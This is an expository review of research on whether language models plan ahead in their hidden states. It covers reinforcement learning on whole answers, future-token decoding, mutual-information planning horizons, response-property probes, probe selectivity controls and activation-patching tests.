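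3-SAT is NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient method for all cases, and a fixed number of layers will certainly not provide one. A transformer nonetheless got 87.5% of the test puzzles right. A critic may fairly say that this is not principled reasoning, but a model can use a fallible shortcut and still have an answer before it begins writing. The objection is strongest against a model that must reply at once. If the model can write intermediate steps, it gets another run through its layers for every token, and Bachmann and Nagarajan cite proofs that transformers which write a chain of thought can express more than those that don't.

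### Training on whole answers

After pretraining, developers commonly use reinforcement learning. The model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more likely. McGoldrick (2026), in *Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors*, writes out the two training procedures side by side. Both raise the probability of one next token at a time. In pretraining the reason is that the token came next in an existing text, and in reinforcement learning it is that the whole answer containing it did well. In its simplest form, the gradient of the expected reward is

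$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R]=\mathbb{E}\left[R(y)\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right]$$

where $R(y)$ is the reward for the complete answer $y$. The same reward multiplies every term, so the first token gets credit for how the answer ends.

Reinforcement learning favours settling on one answer, whereas cross-entropy penalises it. Suppose the right answer is "accountant" 70% of the time, "bookkeeper" 20% and "teller" 10%, and a correct answer receives a reward of 1. A model that samples answers in those proportions, as pretraining would have it do, gets an average reward of 0.54 ($0.7^2+0.2^2+0.1^2$). A model that always answers "accountant" gets 0.70. The hidden states at the end of the prompt should therefore determine more of the answer in a model trained with reinforcement learning. This is only a prediction from the objective, however, and the model could instead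 settle on its answer a few tokens into the output.

Rewarding the whole answer does not automatically train a model to look ahead either. Bachmann and Nagarajan observe that the updates still amount to teacher forcing on text the model wrote itself. They also doubt that a model that cannot plan could discover the right plan from feedback on finished answers. Their results support this doubt. A model that has learnt the shortcut picks an arm at random and follows it without error, so on a star with two arms the reward shows only whether the first choice was right. GPT-2 Large had the same information when it was trained on the first choice alone, and its accuracy never exceeded 50%.

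Reinforcement learning looks much more promising when the model can write before it answers. It can then write the path from the goal back to the start, which is the version of the task that nearly every model learnt, and copy it in the right order. In the *FAQ*, Nagarajan agrees that reinforcement learning or chain of thought would help here, but asks whether they can teach skills the model shows no trace of, and what happens when rewards are rare. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) applies the idea to ordinary text. The model reasons about what the next segment will be and is rewarded according to the segment that actually follows. This gives it a target longer than one token, but it can again reason in writing first.

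Written reasoning also changes how models fail. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025) examined the reasoning that DeepSeek's R1 model produced on large path-finding problems. When R1 wrongly concluded that no path existed, it had typically overlooked a connection early on and so ruled out the correct branch. Its later steps were consistent with that mistake. This is much closer to the compounding of errors that LeCun described than to the path-star failure, because R1 was searching but made an error along the way.

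It is hard to predict how rewarding a model for its final answer will affect what it encodes before its first output token. The reward encourages planning, but it applies equally whether the plan is in the model's hidden states or in the text it writes, and for a long problem the text has room for more of the plan.

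## How many tokens ahead hidden states carry information

Researchers can test how far ahead a trained model prepares, without assuming what it is planning, by measuring how well its hidden states predict what it writes one, five or fifty tokens later. The distance over which the hidden states carry this information is called the planning horizon. A long horizon would not by itself prove forward planning in Hanna and Ameisen's causal sense.

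### Decoding the next few words and the next paragraph

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) took a single hidden state from GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, and tried to recover the next four tokens the model would write. Their simplest method was a linear map from the state to each token. Their best method was a form of activation patching, in which they copied the state into a run on an unrelated prompt and let GPT-J decode it. Instead of words, that prompt consisted of ten vectors trained to bring out what the state contained about later tokens.

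The best method predicted the token after next correctly more than 48% of the time, compared with 20.1% for a table of which token usually follows which. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers, whereas for the immediate next token it peaked in the last layer. It rose from 26% when GPT-J's confidence in its next token was below 30% to 95% when that confidence was above 90%. The method did slightly worse on names than on text in general, which suggests that it wasn't mostly completing names such as "New York".

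The 48% accuracy overstates how much information the hidden state itself contains. According to the paper's formulas, GPT-J receives the correct first token when it decodes the second. For example, with the state from "Madison Square Garden is located in", it receives "New" and has to produce "York". The linear maps did not receive the first token, and they were right only about a quarter of the time at the same layer. The test also used only positions where GPT-J had predicted the real next token correctly, which favours predictable text.

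Pochinkov, Benoit and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting Paragraphs from LLM Token Activations*, applied the transplant to whole paragraphs. They asked Gemma 2 9B to write about one topic and then another, and copied the hidden states at the blank line between the two paragraphs, from every layer, into a run whose prompt was only a blank line. They then measured the distance in meaning between the resulting text and the original second paragraph, where 0 is a perfect match. The distance averaged 0.214, compared with 0.973 without the transplant. Because the top layer reveals the next token, they also tried supplying the first one or two tokens of the original paragraph instead, which gave distances of 0.616 and 0.303. The transplant thus brought the text somewhat closer to the original than two supplied tokens did. In informal trials with more complex topics, the output kept only part of the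 topic. For example, "alternative energy storage" produced text about alternative energy sources.

*ParaScopes* (Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues, 2025) used more varied essays and a smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, and found that the states at a paragraph break carried about five tokens' worth of information about the upcoming text. A linear map from these states recovered the subject much better than the details. It produced a paragraph in the same field as the original, or a related one, 76% of the time, but matched the original in moderate detail only 3% of the time. Transplanting the states produced a match in moderate detail 15% of the time.

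They also tried to decode an outline of the whole reply from the hidden state at the newline after the prompt. The decoded subject was at least loosely right in 61% of cases, but even minimal details matched in only 24%. The prompts gave the title and topics of each piece, so a predictor given only the prompt might well have identified the subject as often.

Pochinkov and colleagues again used Gemma 2 9B and pairs of unrelated topics, this time transplanting hidden states from tokens around the paragraph break. Similarity to the second topic averaged 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. They call this myopic, and it suggests that the model forms its plan for a paragraph just as the paragraph begins. But when the prompt has already named both topics, later positions can look up the second one there, so the model doesn't have to carry it through every word of the first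 paragraph. The horizon of a single hidden state can therefore be much shorter than that of the whole model.

### Measuring shared information without a probe

In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, a team at Carnegie Mellon University therefore considered the hidden states of the entire prompt together. For a prompt of $T$ tokens and a model of $L$ layers, they collected

$$H=\{h_t^{\ell} : 1\le t\le T,\ 1\le \ell\le L-1\}$$

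where $h_t^{\ell}$ is the hidden state at position $t$ after layer $\ell$. In one of their tasks, $H$ contains about 590,000 numbers on average, far too many for a direct estimate of how much information it shares with anything else.

They compressed it with a vector-quantized variational autoencoder (VQ-VAE), a network that replaces its input with one entry from a short numbered list. An encoder turns $H$ into a single vector $r$. The program then picks the nearest of $K$ stored vectors $e_1,\dots,e_K$:

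$$Z_H=\arg\min_k \lVert r-e_k\rVert^2$$

A decoder reconstructs $H$ from that stored vector alone. Training minimizes the reconstruction error, with extra terms that keep the stored vectors distinct and all in use. In the horizon experiments, $K$ was 256, so the code $Z_H$ is a number from 1 to 256 that roughly identifies the kind of internal state the prompt produced. A second VQ-VAE, with 64 codes, did the same for the final-layer state at each later position, which determines the next token there. Neither network receives information about which later text goes with which prompt.

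The researchers then ran many texts through the model, counted how often each pair of codes occurred together, and computed the mutual information:

$$I(Z_A;Z_B)=\sum_{a,b}p(a,b)\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

If the two codes are independent, the fraction is always 1 and the sum is zero. If each code has two equally common values and one always determines the other, the sum is one bit. To get a horizon curve, they computed this for the prompt's code and the code $\tau$ tokens into the output, and divided by the largest value on the curve:

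$$\mathrm{nMI}(\tau)=\frac{I(Z_H;Z_{T+\tau})}{\max_n I(Z_H;Z_{T+n})}$$

They prefer this to probes partly because a powerful probe may learn to work out later tokens in ways the model does not. They also object that a probe's error depends on how much its target varies. Suppose $X$ is a random number from 1 to 10. One target is always 0, and another equals $X$ half the time and is otherwise 0. A probe predicts the first target perfectly and the second poorly, although $X$ carries no information about the first and 1.66 bits about the second. When the researchers tried probes on one of their own tasks, the probes clearly beat chance only for the immediate next token, and their accuracy hardly varied across later tokens.

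Mutual information can be low even when a token is easy to predict. A token that is always the same has zero mutual information with the hidden states, so a dip in the curve may only mean that the model has few options at that point. The compression is also very lossy. In the task with 590,000 numbers, the typical reconstruction error was 75% as large as the original, so the compression could easily lose a plan that occupied a small part of the hidden states.

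In tests on artificial data with known mutual information, the codes ranked the cases correctly, and larger codebooks brought the estimates closer to the true values. But the researchers warn that only relative comparisons within one experiment are meaningful, because the number of codes limits the mutual information and compression discards an unknown amount. A value of 0.2 at ten tokens therefore means that the prompt's code shares a fifth as much information with that position as with the best one, and doesn't measure how much of the tenth token the model has planned.

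### Grammar, paths and ordinary text

The first task was to continue strings of 16 to 67 tokens from an artificial grammar, in which mostly local rules determine what can come next. The team trained models with the GPT-3 Small architecture from scratch. The shared information was highest for the first output token and had fallen to about a fifth of that by $\tau=10$. A model more than twice as large showed the same rapid fall.

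The second task was to find a path through a graph, given as a shuffled list of connections. Each graph had two paths from the start to the goal, at least one decoy path of the same length that led elsewhere, and some short dead ends. On four-node paths, the prompt's code contained more information about the second intermediate node than about the first. On six-node paths, the information stayed comparatively high throughout instead of fading as it did for the grammar. The researchers suggest that the models work backwards from the goal, as one would to solve the path-star task.

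To test whether the models also kept the correct path they did not write, the team looked at problems a model had solved. They divided the information the prompt's code had about that path by the information it had about a decoy.

| Path | Training | Accuracy | Other correct path ÷ decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 nodes | next token | 92% | 7.60 |
| 4 nodes | next two tokens | 88% | 6.29 |
| 6 nodes | next token | 60% | 1.45 |
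| 6 nodes | next two tokens | 85% | 1.82 |

All the ratios are above 1, so the models kept more information about the unused correct path than about the decoy. The drop from short to long paths is harder to interpret because the team compared codes for whole paths when the paths were short, but averaged over single nodes when they were long.

The 92% accuracy on short paths is good evidence that ordinary next-token training can produce real look-ahead. This contrasts with the path-star results, perhaps because the dead ends prevent the model from finding the next node by simple lookup. The 60% accuracy on long paths is much weaker evidence. Two of the three long arms lead to the goal, so a model that picked one at random and followed it without error would succeed about 67% of the time. Yet the prompt code of the model that scored 60% also contained comparatively high information about later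 nodes, so a flat horizon curve can occur without any sign of successful planning.

Multi-token training made no consistent difference. On the grammar, the information faded slightly more slowly over the first ten tokens. On the long paths, the information was spread a little more evenly and accuracy was much higher. On the short paths, however, both accuracy and the ratio were lower.

*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) questions what can be concluded when a decoder recovers an unused path from a hidden state. The model may have computed where that path leads, or the state may only encode the graph, from which the decoder reconstructs the path. In the Carnegie Mellon experiment, a ratio above 1 might also be a by-product of finding one answer rather than a sign of comparing two, because a search back from the goal passes through both correct paths and never reaches the decoy.

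Sion's attempt to read the paths a model did not choose failed. On pairs of small symbolic worlds, a probe scored 2.0%, while a predictor given only the text and the model's choice scored 19.5%. Another test, which held the choice and some of the relevant internal vectors fixed, scored 52.1%, against 50% for guessing. Sion does not conclude that the models lack representations of unchosen paths.

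For ordinary text, *Internal Planning in Language Models* mainly measures how far back a model draws information from. In an eight-layer model trained on web pages, the state that determines the next token shared the most information with the last layers and the most recent 16 positions of the prompt, and most of that information came from the last position. This is a reason to focus on the state at the end of the prompt, but it does not show how much information hidden states carry about natural-language tokens at each distance ahead.

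### Predictability as the output accumulates

Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, measured how the horizon changes while a model writes. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to guess the heights of random British adults, 60 guesses in a row. Each model produced 69 sequences, each from a different starting height, with greedy decoding. The team then fitted linear regressions of the form

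$$y_{t+\Delta}=\phi_t\,\omega_\Delta+b_\Delta$$

where $\phi_t$ is the hidden state at position $t$, $y_{t+\Delta}$ is the number written $\Delta$ tokens later, and $\omega_\Delta$ and $b_\Delta$ are fitted. The distances went up to 172 tokens, or about 58 guesses.

Hidden states in almost all layers carried some information about later guesses, but the amount fell sharply with distance. At a fixed distance of eight tokens, or roughly three guesses, the share of variation that the regression explained rose as the output grew longer, to nearly 0.8 for Llama and almost 1.0 for Qwen.

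Yan and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule. If $I$ is the context so far and $s$ a possible complete reply, then

$$P(s\mid I)\propto P(I\mid s)\,P(s)$$

The prior $P(s)$ reflects how common a reply $s$ is in this kind of task, and $P(I\mid s)$ measures how well the context $I$ fits that reply. The paper suggests that a human-written prompt differs from the text that models produce, so it leaves the model uncertain and the plan depends mostly on the prior. As the model's own text accumulates, the context fits fewer replies and the plan shifts towards one of them. On this account, early states predict later words poorly because the model changes its plan.

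The regressions don't establish this, since a plan that later changes and a plan that never existed would both make early states poor predictors. One simpler explanation for the rise is that later states can draw on more of the earlier guesses. A predictor given only those guesses might improve just as much. Another is repetition, which is common with greedy decoding. If the model repeated itself here, late states would predict later numbers for the same reason that a state predicts the sequence 0, 2, 4, 6. Overfitting is also a concern, with only 69 sequences and thousands of numbers in each hidden state, although the type of regression used (LASSO) limits it by setting many weights to zero.

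The second experiment looked only at outputs. The models saw 64 numbers drawn from a bell curve and had to continue the series. The team then gave each model its own continuation as the new examples. According to the theory, the first number the model produced should now be less biased. Across seven different true means, Llama's first number moved significantly closer to the true mean in three cases and significantly further away in two. With a true mean of 10, it averaged −1.91 after the real samples and 9.39 after Llama's own. Qwen's first number did not change significantly in any of the seven cases.

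Dong and colleagues probed for properties of whole answers and found that predictability dips in the middle of the answer, so it does not rise steadily in every kind of answer.

In the height task, "fixed at the start" can mean either that the prompt determines the guesses or that they can be read off before the model generates any. Under greedy decoding, the prompt determines all 60 guesses, because the same prompt always leads to the same output. Even then, the information needed to read off the fortieth guess may not exist in usable form until the model has computed the previous 39. Under sampling, the same prompt can lead to different guesses.

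### Short horizons in ordinary text

In general text, hidden states seem to carry information only a short distance ahead. *Where's the Plan?* (2026), which mainly studies rhyme, includes a control experiment on varied text. Linear probes predicted the token eight places ahead no better than a baseline that used only token frequencies. However, this result is an average over all positions. If a probe predicted the token eight places ahead 90% of the time at one position in fifty and 5% of the time elsewhere, its average accuracy would be 6.7%, which could easily be mistaken for no planning.

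Probing for the token at a fixed position also misses preparation whose timing is flexible. A model might represent "accountant" at the end of the prompt and be almost certain to use the word, but use it after two words in one reply and after nine in another. A probe for the profession would succeed, but a probe for the eighth token would mostly fail. This fits the results of Pochinkov and colleagues, who recovered the subject of the next paragraph much more easily than its details.

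We should also expect a short average horizon from the training objective, because it gives little reward for preparing a word early when the words in between make it easy to predict. The same training method produced a curve that fell quickly for the grammar but stayed flat or rose for the paths, where the first step depends on where each path ends. A horizon measured on ordinary text is therefore not necessarily the limit of what a model can prepare.

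Models do not always look ahead when a task requires it. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had models count digits step by step in writing to decide whether a total was odd or even. Their probes could not recover the answer from the hidden states until the model had counted the last digit. Without written steps, the models did little better than chance on this task, so the hidden states probably did not contain the answer any earlier.

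## Predicting properties of a whole answer from the end of the prompt

A probe that cannot predict the eighth word of a reply may still predict that the reply will be long or that it will mention a fox. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, trained probes to predict six such properties from hidden states that models had computed before generating any output. The probes beat chance on all six, and the team concluded that language models plan at least part of their whole response in advance. Hanna and Ameisen later repeated one of the six experiments, added an intervention, and got a very different result.

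### The six properties

For each prompt $x$, Dong and colleagues let the model write its reply $y$ with greedy decoding and computed a property $g(y)$, such as the number of tokens. They then trained a probe $f_\theta$ to predict that property from the hidden state $H_x^{l}$ after layer $l$:

$$f_\theta(H_x^{l}) \approx g(y)$$

They count any prediction clearly better than chance as "response planning".

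| Property | The model's task | What the probe predicts | Datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Answer a general request | Number of tokens | UltraChat, AlpacaEval |
| Reasoning steps | Solve a maths problem in numbered steps | Number of steps, up to 8 | GSM8K, MATH |
| Story character | Add a sentence that introduces an animal | Which of four animals | TinyStories, ROCStories |
| Multiple-choice answer | Explain briefly, then choose | Which option, A to E | CommonsenseQA, SocialIQA |
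| Answer confidence | Analyse a hard question, then choose | Whether the choice is correct | MedMCQA, ARC-Challenge |
| Factual consistency | Discuss a statement, then give a verdict | Whether the verdict fits the facts | CREAK, FEVER |

The name "answer confidence" is misleading because the label records only whether the answer was right. The factual consistency label is similar. Both require an answer key, so neither can be determined from the reply alone. A model that gets a medical question wrong presumably did not plan to, so a probe that predicts these labels is more naturally described as measuring how hard the question is for the model.

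The models were Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B, each in a base version (pretraining only) and a version tuned to follow instructions. Prompts for the base models included a few worked examples to show the format.

Dong and colleagues took care to exclude what they call first-token shortcuts. For example, if a model must answer yes or no in the language of the question, French or English, a probe could tell "oui" or "non" from "yes" or "no" just by detecting the language of the next word. They therefore asked for an explanation before the answer, and discarded stories with an animal in the first two words and replies that opened with the chosen option. They also balanced the classes, so guessing scores about 0.25 for the four animals, 0.2 for the five options and 0.5 for the two yes-or-no properties.

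Each probe was a small network with one hidden layer of between 1 and 1,024 units. The team tried eleven sizes on every layer of the model, or 352 combinations for a 32-layer model, and reported the test score of the best combination, averaged over three random seeds. The paper doesn't specify whether the team chose the best combination by validation or test score. Choosing by test score would inflate the results somewhat.

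A larger problem is that some of the hidden states did not come from the end of the prompt. To get more examples, the team also cut replies off several tokens before the revealing word, or before the end, and recorded the hidden state at the cut. The step counts in these examples are the steps remaining. A model about to finish its last step is probably easy to recognise, so if the test data also contained such examples, as the description suggests, the scores for length and steps are higher than they would be with prompt-end states alone. The paper also plots the scores for the animal and for correctness by position, and these are high at the very start.

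### How well the probes did

For length and reasoning steps, the main measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the probe puts the replies in the right order and 0 if its order is unrelated to the true one. The columns headed "new" show results for probes that Dong and colleagues trained on one dataset and tested on the other.

| Model | Length, same dataset | Length, new | Steps, same dataset | Steps, new |
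|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, tuned | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2 7B, tuned | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Llama 2 7B, tuned | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3 8B, tuned | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2 7B, base | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| Llama 2 7B, base | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.57 |

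The paper attributes the ability to plan length and steps largely to fine-tuning. The table supports this for length but not for steps. On steps, the base version of Qwen2 scored slightly higher than the tuned one on the same dataset, and on the new dataset the base versions did as well as the tuned ones or better. The difference in length scores may also come from the prompts, because worked examples show a base model how long an answer should be and leave less variation to predict.

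The rank correlations also make the probes look more accurate than their raw predictions are. For the tuned version of Llama 2 on the new maths dataset, the rank correlation between predicted and actual steps was 0.47, but the ordinary (Pearson) correlation was only 0.12. The probe put the problems roughly in order, but its predicted step counts were far off.

The paper shows the scores for the other four properties only in a bar chart. All of them were better than guessing, including on new datasets. For the animal, Hanna and Ameisen's replication found an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7 for Llama 3 8B, which they describe as similar to the original. F1 combines the share of the probe's "fox" predictions that are right with the share of actual foxes that it finds.

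The transfer between datasets shows that the probes did not merely learn quirks of one dataset. Dong and colleagues also take it as a sign that the probes detect something general about how models plan. But a probe that detects only the length of a problem would transfer too, because a long maths problem probably needs more steps than a short one in either dataset.

### Layers, model size and the middle of the answer

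Length and step count were easiest to read in the middle layers and somewhat harder to read in the top layers. The animal and the chosen option were easiest to read in later layers, and correctness was about equally readable in all but the first few. Dong and colleagues argue that the properties result from learned computation and not from simple correlations, because they emerge gradually instead of being present in the initial embeddings.

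This argument is weak, because the same rise would appear if the last position only collected the topic of the prompt. The last token of most of these prompts is the same marker for every question, so the initial vector at that position contains nothing about the question. Information about the prompt has to reach it through attention, layer by layer.

To study scale, the team probed ten tuned models from four families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, for length and for the animal. Larger models scored higher within each family, but not reliably across families. The gains were small, with fitted slopes of 0.019 for the animal (in F1) and 0.042 for length (in rank correlation). The paper doesn't give the unit of size, but on any usual logarithmic scale, a model ten times larger would gain at most about 0.06 for the animal and 0.14 for length. Larger models also have longer hidden-state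 vectors, which give a probe more features to use. In Hanna and Ameisen's replication on the newer Qwen3 models, scores for the animal did not rise consistently with size. The versions with 8 and 32 billion parameters scored near 0.6, and the others, including the one with 14 billion, scored below 0.5.

The team also probed for two properties, the animal and correctness, throughout the reply. The probes did well at the start, worse in the middle and better again towards the end. Dong and colleagues describe this as three phases, in which the model outlines the answer, then attends to local wording, and finally has enough context to make the outcome clear. The dip may instead come from the training data, which consisted of hidden states from the end of the prompt and from points where the reply was cut off, several tokens before the word that revealed the property. If most cuts were close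 to that word, the probes had seen few hidden states from the middle and would do worst there even if the information never faded. A dip could also occur if the model retrieves information from the prompt when it needs it later in the reply, as may have happened with the paragraph topics.

Finally, the researchers asked the models, in separate runs, to estimate how long their answer would be and which animal they would choose. The base models performed at or below chance, and the tuned ones did only slightly better, far below the probes. The paper concludes that models encode more about their plans than they can explicitly access. That may be true, but the comparison favours the probes, which learnt from many labelled replies while the models had few or none. Asking for an estimate also changes the prompt, and therefore the state at its end, so the models had to predict how they would respond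 to a different prompt. They also had to estimate length in tokens, which they rarely have reason to count.

### What the prompt already determines

If a story prompt is set beside a pond, the hidden state at the end of the prompt will probably contain something about ponds, since that is useful for almost any continuation. When the model later reaches the animal, it attends to the word "pond" and writes "duck". A probe trained on many such stories can learn that states encoding a pond tend to precede ducks. It can then predict the duck correctly even though the model had not selected an animal when the probe's input was recorded. The prompt influenced both the hidden state and the choice of duck, so the probe can succeed even if the hidden state had no effect on that choice.

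Greedy decoding makes this problem general. As with the height guesses, the prompt $x$ then determines the reply and every property of it. It also determines the hidden state $h$, so in terms of mutual information

$$I(h;g)\le I(x;g)=H(g)$$

where $H(g)$ is the entropy of the property, meaning all the uncertainty there was about it to begin with. The text of the prompt always contains at least as much information about the reply as any hidden state does. A successful probe can therefore only show that the model has put the information into a more convenient form.

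That can still be an interesting finding, depending on how much work the conversion takes. The multiple-choice task provides the strongest evidence of the six. Whether the right option is B or D depends on the arbitrary order of the options, so the letter is hard to guess from the topic or length of the question. One example asks where Sammy might go to be where the people are, and offers a race track, populated areas, the desert, an apartment and a roadblock. Predicting "B" requires answering the question, which a probe with 32 hidden units that sees one vector is very unlikely to do. If the probe succeeds, the model had very probably worked out the answer by the end of the prompt. Length provides the weakest evidence, because anyone can guess that a request for an essay will get a longer reply than a request for a capital city.

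Dong and colleagues compared their classification probes with random guessing, not with a predictor that uses only the prompt's text. Such a predictor should be about as simple as the probe, since a sufficiently capable one could answer the question itself. Other researchers have made this comparison for correctness, with mixed results. The most favourable result comes from *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), where a linear probe on the last prompt token predicted with an AUC of 0.881 whether a model's first attempt at a program would pass its tests. (AUC is the chance that the probe ranks a random success above a random failure, so guessing gives 0.5.) Prompt length alone gave 0.657, but length is a crude summary of a prompt, and a predictor that used the words might have done much better.

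*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) used stronger baselines, including one based on the question's category, which roughly indicates its difficulty. Hidden states predicted correctness only 2.4 percentage points better than the best baseline, which is within the noise, and 2.5 points worse on obscure questions. They were more useful for predicting whether the model would refuse to answer or make something up, where they beat a classifier based on word frequencies by 7.4 points, and by 9.6 points on questions about events after the model's training data ended. The paper's explanation is that the model itself decides whether to refuse, so its hidden states must encode that decision. However, a refusal is usually clear from its opening words, so this signal may mostly be information about the next token.

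Comparing two sampled answers to the same question, one right and one wrong, also removes the influence of the prompt entirely. The prompt-end state is identical for both, so it cannot predict which is right. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), which studies models that run the same layers several times, examined hidden states from the prompt and the first few dozen tokens of the answer. Across different questions, these states did not beat every predictor based on the visible text. Between two answers to the same question, they still carried some signal about which was correct, which can only have arisen after the model began to write.

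Dong and colleagues leave sampling for future work, suggesting either averaging a property over, say, ten sampled replies or training the probe to predict the whole distribution. This would fit the earlier argument that pretraining rewards a state that represents each candidate with its probability. Under greedy decoding, a state that gives the fox 40% and the rabbit 35% could lead to the same label as a state that represents only the fox.

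### Probes that do the work themselves

A probe may also extract a property that the model never worked out. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, note that if a representation preserves everything about its input, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it. They proposed a way to measure how far this happens. Their example was a probe that labels each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it fixed, so that "dog" might always count as an adverb. The model has no reason to represent these labels, so the probe has to memorise them. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

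$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy}_{\text{real}}-\text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}$$

Given hidden states from ELMo, a 2018 language model, a probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% of the real labels and 92.8% of the random ones right. A linear probe did about as well on the real labels (97.2%) but much worse on the random ones (71.2%). The larger probe could learn almost any labelling, so its accuracy on the real labels is little evidence about ELMo. With only 10 hidden units, accuracy fell to 80.6% on the random labels but was still 97.2% on the real ones.

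By this standard, Dong and colleagues' probes look fairly good. Their scores levelled off at about 8 hidden units for correctness, 16 for length and steps, and 32 for the animal and the chosen option. Their comparison of layers is less secure, because a layer can score well by preserving the input well. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second gave clearly higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0 points). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read in the first layer, which helps a probe that memorises.

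*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation genuinely encodes the property. This inference is less reliable for whole prompts than for words. Because words recur, a probe that has memorised a random label for "dog" can use it again in the test. Prompts mostly don't recur, and no probe could predict random labels for prompts it has never seen. Its control score would therefore be at chance, and its selectivity would look excellent even if it only detected the prompt's length.

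A useful control for prompts must assign random labels to a feature that recurs across prompts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict which hidden states from a chain of thought will restore the correct answer when patched into another run. States from early in the chain restore it more often, so a probe might score well by detecting only the position. One control gives all states at the same position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the shuffled control, on average by 0.284 in AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The shuffled control would also work for stories if the animal labels were shuffled among all the stories set near water. A probe that still did better with the true labels would be detecting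 more than the setting.

A high score on a control task can reflect what the representation contains as well as what the probe can memorise. A hidden state usually reveals which word it belongs to, which makes random labels easier to learn. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method meant to leave little for the probe itself to learn, and it still scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels.

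Even a perfectly selective probe does not show whether the model uses the information the probe finds. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help. A probe still recovered the tense of new sentences from one of these networks with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% from a network trained on mixed tenses and 50% by guessing. Much of this accuracy came from the networks' pretrained word vectors. When the networks started from random vectors instead, accuracy fell to about 63%, but it was still practically the same whether or not tense had been useful in training.

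In a further experiment with artificial strings, Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter "c" at random into half of them. The letter was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. Networks with smaller internal vectors retained less of this information. All the networks were tiny by current standards, with at most a few hundred units. The hidden states of the models that Dong and colleagues probed have thousands of numbers, which leaves plenty of room for information that no later step uses. Ravichander and colleagues conclude that a failed probe can be more informative than a successful one, and they recommend intervening on the representations.

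### Patching the end of the prompt

Hanna and Ameisen did this for the story animals, first reproducing the probe. They took the opening sentences of 1,000 children's stories, asked each model to add a sentence introducing a new animal, and kept the stories that led to one of the model's four most common animals, typically 600 or more. They then used a probe with 64 hidden units to predict the animal from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. For Llama 3 8B, the probe achieved the good scores already mentioned at every layer except the first.

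Then they paired each prompt with a random one that had led to a different animal. For example, a story about polishing a car might have led to a fox, and a story about a picnic to a rabbit. They would run the model on the picnic story and store the hidden states at its last token after every layer. Then they would run it on the car story, replace the hidden states at the last token with the stored ones, and let the model continue. The first word would necessarily be the same as after the picnic story, but every later word could attend both to the replaced position and to the unchanged text about the car.

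If the information that the probe reads determines the animal, the model should now write "rabbit". Every model tested did so in under 10% of cases, and changed the animal at all in under 30%. So the models usually wrote their original animal, even though their first word and everything stored at the last position of the prompt came from another story. Llama 3 8B, the only model that both teams used, responded most. The largest Qwen3 model was not tested because the software did not support it.

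Some of the apparent successes may also be due to chance. If the patch only disturbed the choice and the model then produced one of the other three common animals at random, a third of the changes would match the second story. The ratio between the two limits is also about a third, although the exact rates differ between models. As with the patch from "France", even a real success would not show whether the state contained "rabbit" or only the picnic.

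Hanna and Ameisen add that the words before the animal rarely prepare for it. In one example, "a small, curious fox" darts into the garage, but many other animals are small and curious. They take this as a hint that their backward condition fails too. However, they give examples but no count, and in one of Dong and colleagues' own examples the preceding word does prepare for the animal. In a story about a car named Dependable, the model introduced "a chatty parrot", and "chatty" suits a parrot much better than a fox. One could measure this by asking people to guess the animal from the text before it.

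Whether the story experiment shows planning depends on the definition. By the decodability standard, which Pochinkov and colleagues also use, the models do plan the animals in their stories. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) requires an early representation of a later token that causally influences all the tokens leading up to that token. Nobody has shown this for the animals, and Dong and colleagues list causal tests as future work.

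The patching test replaced the entire state at the position that the probe had read, at every layer, so the patch could not have failed so often if that state alone had determined the animal. The test is much less conclusive about the rest of the prompt. Chat models usually have several fixed tokens between the user's text and the reply, and each of those positions can attend to the story too. If the model had represented "fox" at four of them, the patch would have removed one copy and left three. Hanna and Ameisen similarly say that if several features contribute to the choice, one would have to find and change them all.

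Patching all the positions after the end of the story at once could test for such copies. If the animal then followed the patch, the choice, or at least the material for it, had been spread over those positions. If it still didn't, the model must be choosing the animal from the text of the story itself as it writes. *Where's the Plan?* found something like this second result with rhymes. The coming rhyme was readable at the line break in several families of models, but all except one of the models kept using the earlier rhyme word rather than the line break.

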